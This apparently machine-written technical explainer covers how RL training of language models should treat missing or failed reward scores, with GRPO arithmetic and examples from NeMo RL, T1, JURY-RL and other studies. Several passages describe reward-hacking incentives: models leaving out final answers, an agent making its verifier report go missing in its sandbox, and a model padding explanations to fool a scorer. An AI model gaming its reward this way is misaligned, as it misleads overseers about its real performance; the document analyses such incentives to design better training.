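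Dropping would favor the slow approach here, but only because timeouts have nothing to do with correctness in this example. Many programs that time out contain an endless loop, and dropping those leaves the loop unpenalized while an ordinary bug gets a negative advantage. A developer can check which case applies by rerunning a random sample of the timed-out programs with a much longer limit. The accidental reward is $c - r$, so the best constant is the average true score of the unscored responses. Zero is nearly right if 2% of the sample passes, but badly wrong if 70% does.

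When an answer can't be parsed, the response itself is usually the cause, since the same parser will fail on the same text every time. Treating the missing score as neutral is riskiest in this case because a model can easily produce malformed output. A model that often gets a hard problem wrong can avoid the penalty by leaving out the final answer.

Judge refusals lie between these cases. If a judge returns no grade because a connection dropped, a retry will probably solve the problem. But a judge may also decline to grade a response because of its content, such as instructions for building a weapon. Dropping such responses means the worst outputs receive no penalty. Filling in a zero penalizes them, but it also penalizes a harmless answer about the history of explosives if the judge refuses to grade that too. A second judge with different instructions, or a separate safety score applied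 to every response, would supply the missing information more directly than any constant.

NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's library for training environments, has a tool for rescoring saved responses. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.rollout_reverification*, the tool's recovery mode selects only judge failures, the one class of failure it counts as recoverable. Full rescoring stops with an error if a scorer is not marked as stateless, unless the user overrides this check. The restriction makes sense because some scores depend on more than the text. A judge can reread a saved essay, but the container in which an agent edited files may no longer exist. The tool also warns that a recovered file merges rewards from two sources, which matters if the judge model or its instructions changed between scorings. In a training run, the retry has to happen before the code computes the advantages, so a slow judge can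 delay the batch.

### When a parse failure deserves a penalty

A penalty makes sense if the model could have avoided the failure by following instructions it had received. That requires a prompt (or earlier training) that specified the format and a parser that accepts every reasonable version of it. If the parser accepts 0.5 but rejects 1/2, the model is penalized for a correct answer. A quick way to check the parser is to have people or a stronger model read a sample of the rejected responses. If they can easily find the final answer, the parser should be fixed first.

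NeMo RL has optional penalties for faults of this kind. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.experience.rollouts*, it can set the reward to zero if the final answer is empty or merely copies the reasoning, if the response contains forbidden tokens, or if the tags around the reasoning are malformed. The check for an empty answer exempts responses that end with a tool call, because they are unfinished rather than faulty.

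If a malformed response gets a reward of zero, its penalty still depends on the other responses in the group. When those are all wrong, every reward is zero and the malformed response isn't penalized. Yin and colleagues gave unparsable answers a reward of −0.5, which avoids this. In a group with three wrong answers and one unparsable one, the advantages are +0.5 for each wrong answer and −1.5 for the unparsable one. The model can thus learn the format on problems it can't solve, but training also reinforces wrong answers for being readable.

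Another option is to bypass the reward and set the advantage directly. According to NVIDIA, NeMo RL lets a developer specify a negative advantage for messages with invalid tool calls or malformed reasoning. The code overwrites the advantage of only those messages, so the other messages in a long agent attempt keep theirs. The penalty doesn't depend on how the rest of the group did, so it doesn't shrink when the other responses are equally bad, and its size needs to be chosen more carefully than that of a penalty in the reward.

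### Separating a failed scorer from a true zero

None of these policies can work if a failed test and a crashed test server both reach the training code as 0.0. In April 2026, NeMo RL issue 431 and draft pull request 2207 proposed a validity mask to distinguish the two cases. NVIDIA's function list from October 2026 contains no helper for reward validity, which suggests that the draft had not been merged in that form, but by then the library had a flag that serves much of the same purpose.

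The flag, `mask_sample`, comes from the environment that scores the response. In NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.base_resources_server*, the result of a scoring call has separate fields for the reward, the flag, the kind of failure and the reason for it. The reward field must hold a number even if the scorer failed, so the flag marks that number as meaningless. By default, NeMo RL drops flagged responses from the loss.

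NVIDIA documents a case in which users should turn off the dropping of flagged responses. NeMo Gym flags attempts that reach the maximum number of iterations, even if they solved the task, and those are worth training on. The flag there reflects how an attempt ended more than whether its score is valid. Dropping these attempts would leave every success that reached the limit unreinforced. The documentation also mentions turning dropping off for controlled comparisons between runs, because the number of flagged responses varies and changes the composition of the batch.

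NeMo RL applies the flag by setting the response's loss multiplier to zero. This discards a valid style score if only the correctness scorer failed, and it does not by itself remove the placeholder reward from the group mean.

Suppose the two unscored programs from the opening example carry placeholder zeros that stay in the mean, while a mask removes those programs from the loss. The mean is 0.25, so before division by the standard deviation, the right answer's advantage is +0.75 and the wrong answer's is −0.25. Without the placeholders, the advantages would be +0.5 and −0.5, so the zeros halve the penalty on the wrong answer. A high enough placeholder would have the opposite effect and could leave even a right answer with an advantage near zero. To remove an invalid score completely, a mask has to apply before the code computes the mean and standard deviation.

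Marking a failed score as NaN distinguishes it from a real zero, but it can turn the whole reward into NaN, even if the component has weight 0 and is kept only for logging. Zero times NaN is NaN, so the code has to skip the component when it adds up the reward.

### Falling back on a coarser score

Sometimes a detailed score is missing but a simpler one is available. For example, a test harness may lose the individual test results but still report whether the program passed. Using the simpler score seems better than inventing a number, but it works only if the two scores are on the same scale.

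In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model with PPO to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal. Each task has a set of assertions, which are separate checks on the result. The reward is $P/20$, where $P$ is the number of assertions that pass. They used a fixed divisor so that a long task with many checks would earn more than a short one. If the report on the assertions is missing or unreadable, the reward is 1 for a solved task and 0 for an unsolved one, so that a solved task never scores zero.

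The median task has four assertions. For such a task, losing the report has a large effect.

| Result on a task with four assertions | Reward with the report | Reward without it |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, all four pass | 0.20 | 1 |
| Unsolved, three pass | 0.15 | 0 |
| Unsolved, none pass | 0 | 0 |

A solved task gets five times as much reward without the report as with it. The recipe samples only one response per task, so the baseline comes from the value function rather than a group mean. If the value function predicts about 0.2 for this kind of task, a solution with a report gets an advantage near zero, and the same solution without one gets about +0.8. An agent that succeeds in more than a fifth of its attempts at a four-assertion task gets more reward, on average, when the report is missing.

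This gives the agent an incentive to make the report go missing. It might be able to, because the verifier writes the report inside the sandbox where the agent has been running commands. Yang and colleagues tag parse failures by cause, which would help them notice a rise. In a check before training, 93% of sampled tasks produced the detailed records. If the other 7% never produce them, the value function can learn the different scale for those tasks, but they still count for more than intended. If half of the attempts on them succeeded, they would contribute 0.035, a tenth of the mean reward of about 0.35.

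The fallback would be easy to put on the right scale. If solving a task means passing all of its $T$ assertions, a solved task without a report should get $T/20$, which is its exact score and can be computed from the length of the test list alone. An unsolved task's score can't be recovered this way, because the pass/fail result doesn't show how many assertions passed. An earlier reward from the same project, $\max(b,\, 0.4\,P/T)$, where $b$ is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, did not have the problem, because a solved task earned 1 with or without the report. Losing the report could only remove partial credit for an unsolved task.

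The model's success rate on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4% to 64.0% during reinforcement learning, so the fallback evidently didn't ruin the run. The result doesn't show whether a consistent scale would have worked better.

Elsewhere in the recipe, the team was stricter about missing data. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through a few of many subnetworks, and the trainer needs a record of which ones were used. When that record is missing, the code aborts the attempt with an error instead of dropping the sample, because dropping it would make the batch depend on whether the recording had worked. For speed, however, the team starts 560 attempts per step and trains on the first 512 to finish. The other 48 are discarded because they were slow, and the team accepts that this slightly disadvantages the longest attempts.

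*VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fallback that keeps the scale intact. It breaks a verifier into individual checks and traces each one to the actions in an agent's attempt that affected it. Each check is marked satisfied, unsatisfied, violated or unknown. All attempts keep an ordinary GRPO advantage based on the final outcome, and the checks only add a bounded correction for particular actions. When the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, the correction is zero and the ordinary advantage remains.

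With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method raised the success rate over plain GRPO from 72.8% to 91.0% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 56.8% to 81.7% on WebShop, a shopping simulation. Most of that gain presumably comes from finer credit assignment rather than the handling of unknowns. But the design is a useful template for partial scores, because a missing detail only removes an adjustment around zero, whereas in T1 it replaces one unit of reward with another. An action that leaves no evidence can still avoid a negative correction, though the final outcome counts against it.

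### Monitored Markov decision processes

The usual model in reinforcement-learning theory is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The agent always sees the reward. In 2024, Parisi and co-authors introduced the monitored MDP, in which the agent's own actions can make rewards visible or invisible. It adds a second process, the monitor, that determines what the agent sees.

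The environment has its own states, actions and rewards $r^E_t$. The monitor has a state $s^M_t$, actions $a^M_t$ and a reward $r^M_t$, which is often a cost for being observed. Instead of the environment reward, the agent receives

$$\hat r^E_t \sim \mathcal{M}(r^E_t,\, s^M_t,\, a^M_t),$$

which is either a number or the symbol $\bot$, meaning that the reward is unobservable. An ordinary MDP is the special case with one monitor state, one monitor action, $r^M_t = 0$ and $\hat r^E_t = r^E_t$, as *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) sets out. The better-known partially observable MDP hides the state of the environment, while the monitored version hides the reward.

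The agent aims to collect as much $r^E + r^M$ as possible, including any reward it can't see, so $\bot$ has no value of its own. Hiding a bad outcome gains the agent nothing, because the outcome still counts in full. A GRPO run that fills in missing scores with a constant optimizes a different objective, because the constant replaces the real reward. This substitution creates the incentive to produce responses that can't be scored.

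Earlier frameworks covered only parts of this situation, according to *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025). In active reinforcement learning, for example, an agent can always see the reward by accepting a penalty. A monitored MDP lets visibility depend on circumstances, such as whether the agent has pressed a button, carries a certain item or is in an area with sensors. In language-model training, the visibility of a score can similarly depend on whether the model keeps its program short enough to finish within the time limit.

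The main lesson from this work is that optimistic exploration can fail when the agent doesn't always see its reward. Under optimism, a standard approach, the agent assumes that anything it hasn't tried is valuable, tries it, and corrects the assumption when it sees the reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives the example of an agent in a grid that can collect a small coin nearby or a large coin farther away. The agent sees what the coins are worth only after pushing a button that turns on observation, which carries a penalty. The optimistic agent assigns both coins the same high value and takes the nearer one. Since it never sees the reward, it never corrects the estimate and keeps taking the small coin forever. Adding informative rewards on the empty tiles doesn't help, because the agent still has to push the button to see them, and pushing it is not part of the best policy.

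*Beyond Optimism* also gives an exploration strategy that provably converges to the best policy when rewards are only sometimes observable, by directing the agent to situations where it can observe them. When some rewards can never be observed, the algorithm in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* is designed to find the policy that does best under the worst values those rewards could have. For a hard coding prompt, this approach would mean scoring an unverifiable program as a failure, which is what filling in a missing score with zero does.

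These guarantees hold for small problems in which an agent can return to the same state many times. A language model almost never writes the same long program twice, so it can't learn the value of an unscored response by waiting for an identical one that gets a score, and would have to generalize from similar responses. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* does this by training a reward model on the visible rewards and using it where rewards are hidden. That can produce good policies even in problems the basic theory classes as unsolvable, but the reward model may also predict high rewards for situations that should get low ones. Unlike the agent in the grid, a developer can also run the tests again on the saved response.

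## Replacing a missing score with an estimate

A predicted score can separate good unscored responses from bad ones, while a constant gives them all the same value. The developer trains a model on responses that have the score, teaching it to predict the score from the prompt and the response, and uses its output wherever the true score is missing. For example, a predictor trained on math problems with reference answers could score answers to forum problems that have none.

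The predictor has to be accurate among responses to the same prompt, not only across prompts. If it has learned which problems are hard but not which answers are right, it gives every response to a prompt nearly the same score. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes most of that score, then divides by the standard deviation, which turns the small remaining differences into full-size advantages. Such a predictor can still look accurate on a test set that mixes easy and hard problems.

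### Training a reward model on incomplete labels

One model can predict several components even if no training example has all of them. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, merged eight datasets to train ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs. One dataset rates helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, while another records only whether a response is safe. The training loss skips the missing ratings:

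$$L = \sum_i \sum_k m_{ik}\,(\hat r_{ik} - r_{ik})^2.$$

A missing rating adds no error and no gradient, so it needs no placeholder. Masking is simpler here than in a GRPO group because each loss term compares a prediction with its own label and doesn't depend on the other responses.

The datasets used different scales, such as 0 to 4 and 1 to 10, so the team converted all ratings to a range of 0 to 1. It kept similar attributes separate if different raters had scored them. Helpfulness, for example, has one output for human ratings and another for GPT-4 ratings.

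Wang and colleagues trained only a final linear layer on a frozen language model. Because the features are fixed, the masked loss splits into 19 separate regressions, so the safety ratings do not affect the predicted score for code readability. Ratings for one attribute can improve predictions for another only if training also changes the shared network.

The finished model gives all 19 scores to any response. It even scores a poem for readability, although it was never trained on a readability label for a poem. A second small network reads the prompt and sets the weight of each score, so it can give readability little weight for poems. The combination scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary reward model of the same size.

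A later refinement gives less weight to attributes whose ratings are spread almost evenly over the scale. Many newer runs, including DeepSeek-V3.2, instead use a language model to grade responses against a written rubric. Adding an attribute then requires writing a new criterion rather than having a labeled dataset.

### Why predicted scores can mislead

Predictions vary less than true scores. Suppose a predictor gives half of the responses 0.7 and the other half 0.3, and these turn out to be right 70% and 30% of the time. The predictions are accurate on average, but their standard deviation is 0.2, while that of the true 0/1 scores is 0.5. If $q$ is the average true score of all responses that look alike to the predictor, then

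$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid q)\big],$$

and the last term is the part that the predictions lose.

In a group that mixes true and predicted scores, a right answer then gets 1 if the run checks it and at most 0.7 if it doesn't. A wrong answer scores at least 0.3 higher if it isn't checked. If the whole group has predicted scores, the predictor's uncertainty is lost when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Two predictions of 0.7 and two of 0.3 become advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if the predictions had been 1 and 0.

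Predictions also get worse as training changes the model, because the predictor learned from responses by an earlier version of the model. They can also be worse on harder problems. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, but many correct solutions got low scores on the harder DAPO-MATH-17k.

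The most serious problem is that training favors responses with high predicted scores, including those the predictor overrates. VeriGate found that training on combined step scores instead of the verifier's scores raised the step scores, while the verifier's scores stayed flat.

### Correcting predictions with observed scores

If a run still obtains some true scores, it can use them to correct the estimates. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the run scores response $i$, and $q_i$ the prediction. The inverse-probability estimate uses only observed scores and scales them up. The doubly robust estimate starts from the prediction and adds a weighted correction:

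$$\hat r_i^{\,\text{IP}} = \frac{m_i r_i}{p_i}, \qquad \hat r_i^{\,\text{DR}} = q_i + \frac{m_i\,(r_i - q_i)}{p_i}.$$

In this example, the run checks each response with probability 0.5 and happens to check responses 1 and 3.

| Response | True score | Prediction | Checked | True score if checked, otherwise prediction | Inverse probability | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | yes | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
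| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | no | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | yes | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The estimates average out correctly even though some, like 2 and −0.4, fall outside the score's range of 0 to 1. Response 1 gets a doubly robust score of 1.3 when checked and 0.7 when not, which averages to 1. Filling the gaps with predictions gives it 0.85 on average. The doubly robust estimate is also less noisy here than the inverse-probability estimate, with variances that add up to 0.54 over the four responses, compared with 2.

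The inverse-probability estimate is correct on average if the code uses the right $p_i$ and every response has some chance of being scored. The doubly robust estimate needs either the right probabilities or predictions that are right on average. If the true probability is $\pi_i$ and the code assumes $p_i$, its average error is

$$(q_i - r_i)\left(1 - \frac{\pi_i}{p_i}\right),$$

which is zero if either factor is zero. For example, suppose the run scores a right answer 60% of the time, the code assumes 80%, and the prediction is 0.9. The inverse-probability estimate averages 0.75 and the doubly robust one 0.975.

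Neither method can recover a score that is never observed. An answer that the parser always rejects has $\pi_i = 0$, so its doubly robust score is just the prediction. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because a response with a 5% chance of being scored gets a weight of 20 when it is scored. The methods work best if the team sets the probabilities itself, for example by sending a random four of every 16 responses to an expensive judge.

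GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which causes two problems. If all responses have the same $p_i$, the inverse-probability estimate is the zero-filled score times a constant. The division cancels that constant, so the weighting has the same effect as filling with zeros. The division also slightly biases the advantages from both estimates, because the standard deviation depends on which responses the run happened to check. Subtracting the mean without dividing, as in the Olmo 3 run, avoids this.

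### Reward imputation in batched bandits

Recommendation systems have a similar gap in their data. An app can record whether a user redeemed the coupon it showed, but not whether the user would have redeemed another one. Researchers model this as a contextual bandit, in which a learner observes a context, picks one action and observes only that action's reward. In the batched version, the learner updates how it chooses only after each batch of a fixed number of steps.

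Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Imputation with Sketching for Contextual Batched Bandits*, fill in the rewards of the actions that the learner did not take. For each action, they fit a linear model $\theta$ of the reward given the context $s$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{observed}} (\theta^\top s - r)^2 \;+\; \gamma \sum_{\text{unobserved}} (\theta^\top s - \hat r)^2 \;+\; \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

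The imputed reward $\hat r$ comes from the model's previous estimate, so it adds no new evidence about the rewards. It keeps the new estimate close to the old one, which reduces variance but carries old errors forward. The imputation rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls this trade-off. The method gradually discounts old imputed rewards. One version also raises $\gamma$ from 10% to 100% over the run, as the estimates improve.

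On coupon data from the WeChat app, imputation gave a conversion rate of 0.881, compared with 0.866 for the best method without it. Another algorithm scored 0.486 with inverse-probability weighting and 0.485 without it. *Contextual Bandit with Missing Rewards* (2020) instead estimates missing rewards from clusters of similar contexts, which improved on a standard algorithm in most tests.

A language-model run could likewise give predicted scores less weight than true ones. Steadily raising the weight of the predicted scores is harder to justify in such a run, because the predictions may get worse as the model changes. It would make sense only if the team kept retraining the predictor on new responses.

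### Labeling unscored data with zero in offline learning

Sometimes a deliberately low estimate works better than a learned one. Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed record of actions without trying new ones, and often only a small part of the record has rewards. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave all the unlabeled data the lowest possible reward, zero. They tested this on a simulated hopping robot, using 10,000 labeled steps and about a million unlabeled ones. Another version kept only the unlabeled steps that scored highly on a cautious value estimate.

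| Labeled data | Unlabeled data | Labeled data only | All unlabeled data set to zero | Selected unlabeled data set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 |

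Zero labels helped in five of the seven cases, and selecting the data made them at least slightly useful in all seven. In the paper's theory, wrong rewards add bias, but the extra data reduce sampling error. If labeled and unlabeled data have the same distribution, zeros shrink all rewards by the same factor and do no harm, much as with scores missing at random. Zeros are nearly correct if the unlabeled behavior is poor. If it is good, the data still help, because offline methods keep the learner close to recorded behavior. Long tasks benefit more because sampling error grows faster with task length than reward bias does. Zero labels do badly when the labeled data are mediocre and the unlabeled data are no better.

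Labeling the unscored examples with zero reward also beat using a learned reward predictor. In a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, zero labels led to a score of 82.7, compared with 17.2 for the labeled data alone and 0 for the predictor. Yu and colleagues suspect that the predictor generalized badly from so few labels. They also point out that a zero label can never overrate an action, because zero is the lowest possible reward. A predictor sometimes overrates actions, and training then favors those actions.

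The result only partly applies to GRPO. An offline learner can use an unlabeled step to learn what an action leads to, even if the reward is wrong. In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group with only zeros, and if only some responses get zeros, those responses become less likely.

### JURY-RL and inconclusive proofs

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu et al., 2026) trained models on 7,500 math problems without using the reference answers. The model writes eight responses to each problem, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. A pipeline then tries to prove the candidate correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One model translates the problem and answer into a formal statement, another checks that the translation has the same meaning, and a third searches for a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, the responses with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

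A missing proof is inconclusive, because the answer may be wrong or the translation or proof search may have failed. The translator handled 95% of MATH-500 but only 67% of problems from the 2025 AIME, a hard competition, so scores are missing more often on hard problems. A proof is not fully reliable either, because it applies to the translated statement rather than the original. On the training set, 84.5% of the answers accepted by proof were right, compared with 75.9% of those accepted by a language-model judge, although the judge accepted more of the right answers (96.1% against 88.0%).

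The simplest fallback is to reward the most common answer anyway. If its share of the group is $v$, the rewards have mean $v$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{majority}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}}, \qquad A_{\text{other}} = -\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}.$$

When seven of the eight responses agree, each of the seven gets an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65. The harm comes from rewarding an answer because it is common, not from the advantages themselves, which a perfect verifier would also produce if seven responses were right. The common answer's share grows, which makes it even more likely to win the next vote, and the other answers disappear whether they are right or wrong. Once all eight agree, every advantage is zero and the model cannot recover from a wrong consensus.

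Falling back to a score of zero for every response in the group avoids this, but the group then gives no reward signal, so the model learns only from problems where its most common answer already has a proof.

The team's own fallback, ResZero, withholds the reward from the majority and compares the remaining answers with each other. Let $M$ be the responses with the majority answer, $R$ the rest, and $\alpha = |M|/G$. For a response in $R$, let $z_i$ be the share of the other responses in $R$ that give the same answer, and $\bar z$ the average of these shares. The reward is

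$$r_i = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(z_i - \bar z) + c\alpha^2 & \text{if } i \in R,\\ -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 & \text{if } i \in M, \end{cases}$$

with $c = 0.01$ in the experiments. The rewards in a group always add up to zero. The table shows the resulting GRPO advantages for two ways the votes could split, using the standard deviation with $G$ in the denominator.

| Votes | Answer | Reward the majority | Zero for all | ResZero |
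|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1 | Most common | +1.00 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 4, 3, 1 | Second | −1.00 | 0 | +0.84 |
| 4, 3, 1 | Single | −1.00 | 0 | −2.42 |
| 7, 1 | Most common | +0.38 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 7, 1 | Single | −2.65 | 0 | +2.65 |

With a 4–3–1 split, ResZero barely penalizes the unproved majority. It mainly reinforces the second most common answer and discourages the one that appears only once. With a 7–1 split, it exactly reverses the majority reward, so the lone answer gets a very large advantage whether or not it is correct. If all eight answers agree, all the rewards are zero, so ResZero does not correct a wrong consensus.

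Chen and colleagues include the factor $\alpha$ to strengthen the correction when the model is more confident. Under GRPO the factor has no effect, because subtracting the mean removes $c\alpha^2$ and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the remaining $\alpha$.

The ablation compares fallbacks by average score on nine benchmarks of math, code and general ability.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
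|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Majority vote without a checker | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Checker, fallback to majority | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Checker, fallback to a random answer | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| Checker, fallback to zero | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Checker, fallback to ResZero | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |

ResZero did best among the fallbacks and roughly matched training on reference answers. It beat the zero fallback by 1.9, 1.2 and 0.7 points. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the zero fallback scored higher on some benchmarks, including AIME 2025 (10.2% against 7.5%), and ResZero scored higher on others, including the AMC competition problems (47.3% against 41.1%).

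Under the paper's definitions, the two majority rows use the same reward, because both give 1 to the most common answer whether or not the proof succeeds. Yet their results differ by up to 7.3 points. That difference must come from chance or from some other change in the setup, and either could also explain a lead of one or two points. The evidence against rewarding the majority is stronger, because both runs scored below the zero fallback on all but one model, where the gap was small.

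When no results are cached, proof checking adds about 200 seconds to a training step that otherwise takes 100, although the added time falls as the same answers recur.

VeriGate falls back on a learned predictor when the verifier marks every response in a group wrong. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this happened on 46% of the prompts in MATH and 83% of those in DAPO-MATH. These groups have no missing scores, but GRPO gets no training signal from them because all the scores are equal. VeriGate instead gives each step of a solution the sum of the predicted scores for that step and all later ones, standardized over the group. If the verifier marks even one response right, its scores alone determine the update.

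Agrawal and colleagues report gains in average accuracy of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Standardizing cancels the effect of any trick that raises all the summed scores in a group by the same amount. It does not cancel the effect of a trick that adds the same amount to every step score, because a step's sum rises more when more steps follow it, which may favor longer solutions. A trick that only some responses use can still be rewarded.

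### How much error an estimate may carry

Random errors mostly slow learning down. Suppose a scorer marks wrong answers as right with probability $a$ and right answers as wrong with probability $b$, whatever the response says. The average score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid r] = a + (1 - a - b)\,r.$$

Subtracting the mean removes $a$, so before any division by the standard deviation, the expected gradient keeps its direction and is multiplied by $1 - a - b$. With $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.15$, it keeps 75% of its magnitude. This no longer holds if the errors depend on the response's content.

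*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tests such errors on a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model explains why an access rule allowed or blocked a request, and the true reward depends on whether the explanation cites the features that determined the decision. Before training the model with various flawed scorers, the researchers measured each scorer's selection error, which is how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half. The model's true reward before reinforcement learning was 0.731.

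| Scorer | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.871 (average of two runs) |
| Can't distinguish some related features | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Ignores irrelevant features in the explanation | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the cited features suffice for the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

Two of the scorers overrate explanations that cite too much, and the model learned to pad its answers. With the sufficiency scorer, the reported reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The scorer that ignores irrelevant features left the model worse than before. Random noise that misreads 15% of the features only weakened learning, even though its selection error of 0.143 was slightly higher than that scorer's. The scorer that checks only the decision failed because it gave almost every response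 full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no signal.

Scorers that overrate responses did about 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error as scorers that underrate them. Repeat runs with other models and settings confirmed that overrating does more damage, but did not confirm the size of the difference. The task is narrow, so the exact thresholds may not apply to other tasks.

Results on more realistic tasks also show that average accuracy is a poor guide. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt et al., 2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial questions, using different language models to grade the answers by rubric. Two low-cost choices of grader scored 1 to 3 points below the best one on average. The better of the two, Gemma 4 26B, cost \$0.45 per thousand medical tasks, compared with \$133 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models used for the final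 evaluation.

On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B had an agreement score (F1) of 0.76 with the evaluation models, and training on its grades gave one of the best results. Qwen3 8B had about the same agreement, but training on its grades left the model worse than before. A grader with an agreement of only 0.54 improved an 8-billion-parameter model but harmed one with 1.7 billion. Plesner and colleagues note that agreement on single criteria doesn't show whether the combined rewards rank the responses to a prompt correctly, and GRPO uses that ranking.

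Therefore, no single error rate makes estimated scores safe to use. Before training, a developer can measure how often the predictor ranks responses to the same prompt in the wrong order, and whether it tends to score too high. Because the model changes during training, the developer has to keep checking the predictor on a random sample of new responses with true scores. Those scores can also supply the correction in the doubly robust estimate, since the developer knows the sampling probability.

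## Matching reward scales across data sources

A verifier usually returns 0 or 1, while a reward model may return anything from −20 to 20. GRPO removes this difference by dividing by each group's standard deviation. Some runs, including Olmo 3's, skip that division, and others divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. In both cases, the raw scale of a source's rewards determines how much that source affects training.

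A batch might have equal numbers of math and chat prompts, with within-group standard deviations of 0.5 for the verifier's math scores and 4 for the raw reward-model scores on chat. After the code subtracts the group mean, the squared advantages average 0.25 for math and 16 for chat, so chat's share of the update is 16/16.25, or 98%. Dividing the reward-model scores by 20, as Yin and colleagues did, would lower chat's share to 14%, and dividing them by 8 would give each source half.

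In general, suppose source $s$ has $n_s$ prompts in the batch and an average within-group variance of $v_s$, and the code divides its scores by $d_s$. Its update share is then

$$\frac{n_s v_s / d_s^2}{\sum_t n_t v_t / d_t^2}.$$

The share depends on the square of the divisor, so it is sensitive to the divisor chosen. Only the spread of scores within each group matters, because the baseline removes differences between groups. If a reward model scores one prompt's responses around 5 and another's around 15, a divisor chosen to match the overall range of scores can be much too large.

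The table compares the main options for this batch. Here $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for prompt $x$, and $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_B$ are standard deviations for the source and the batch.

| Method | Advantage | What it equalizes | Chat's update share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division | $r_i - \mu_x$ | The value of one reward point | 98% |
| Divide per batch | $(r_i - \mu_x)/\sigma_B$ | The overall size of each update | 98% |
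| Divide per group | $(r_i - \mu_x)/\sigma_x$ | All prompts whose rewards differ | 50% |
| Divide per source | $(r_i - \mu_x)/\sigma_s$ | Sources, in proportion to their prompts | 50% |
| Fixed divisor (20 for chat) | $(r_i - \mu_x)/d_s$ | Whatever the developer chose it to | 14% |
| Bounded rescaling (−20 to 20 becomes 0 to 1) | $(r_i - \mu_x)/40$ | The largest possible difference | 4% |
| Quantile scores | $\Phi^{-1}(u_i)$ | The range of advantages in each group | Depends on how the scores are spaced |

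### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Dividing by each group's standard deviation, $\sigma_x$, works without knowing the reward scales, but it changes which prompts count most. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. For a right-or-wrong score, $\sigma_x = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The expected gradient is proportional to $\nabla_\theta p$ without the division and roughly proportional to $\nabla_\theta p / \sigma_x$ with it. The table shows the effect in groups of 16, with the variance computed by dividing by $G$.

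| Right answers | $\sigma_x$ | Advantage gap between right and wrong, undivided | Gap, divided | Sum of squared advantages, undivided | Sum, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 0.24 | 1 | 4.13 | 0.94 | 16 |
| 8 of 16 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 16 |
| 15 of 16 | 0.24 | 1 | 4.13 | 0.94 | 16 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes a point of reward count about twice as much on a very easy or very hard prompt as on one that the model gets right half the time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias. Their method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), still subtracts the group mean but drops both this division and the original loss's division by response length. Their main comparison makes both changes at once, so it can't show how much each contributed to the shorter wrong answers they found.

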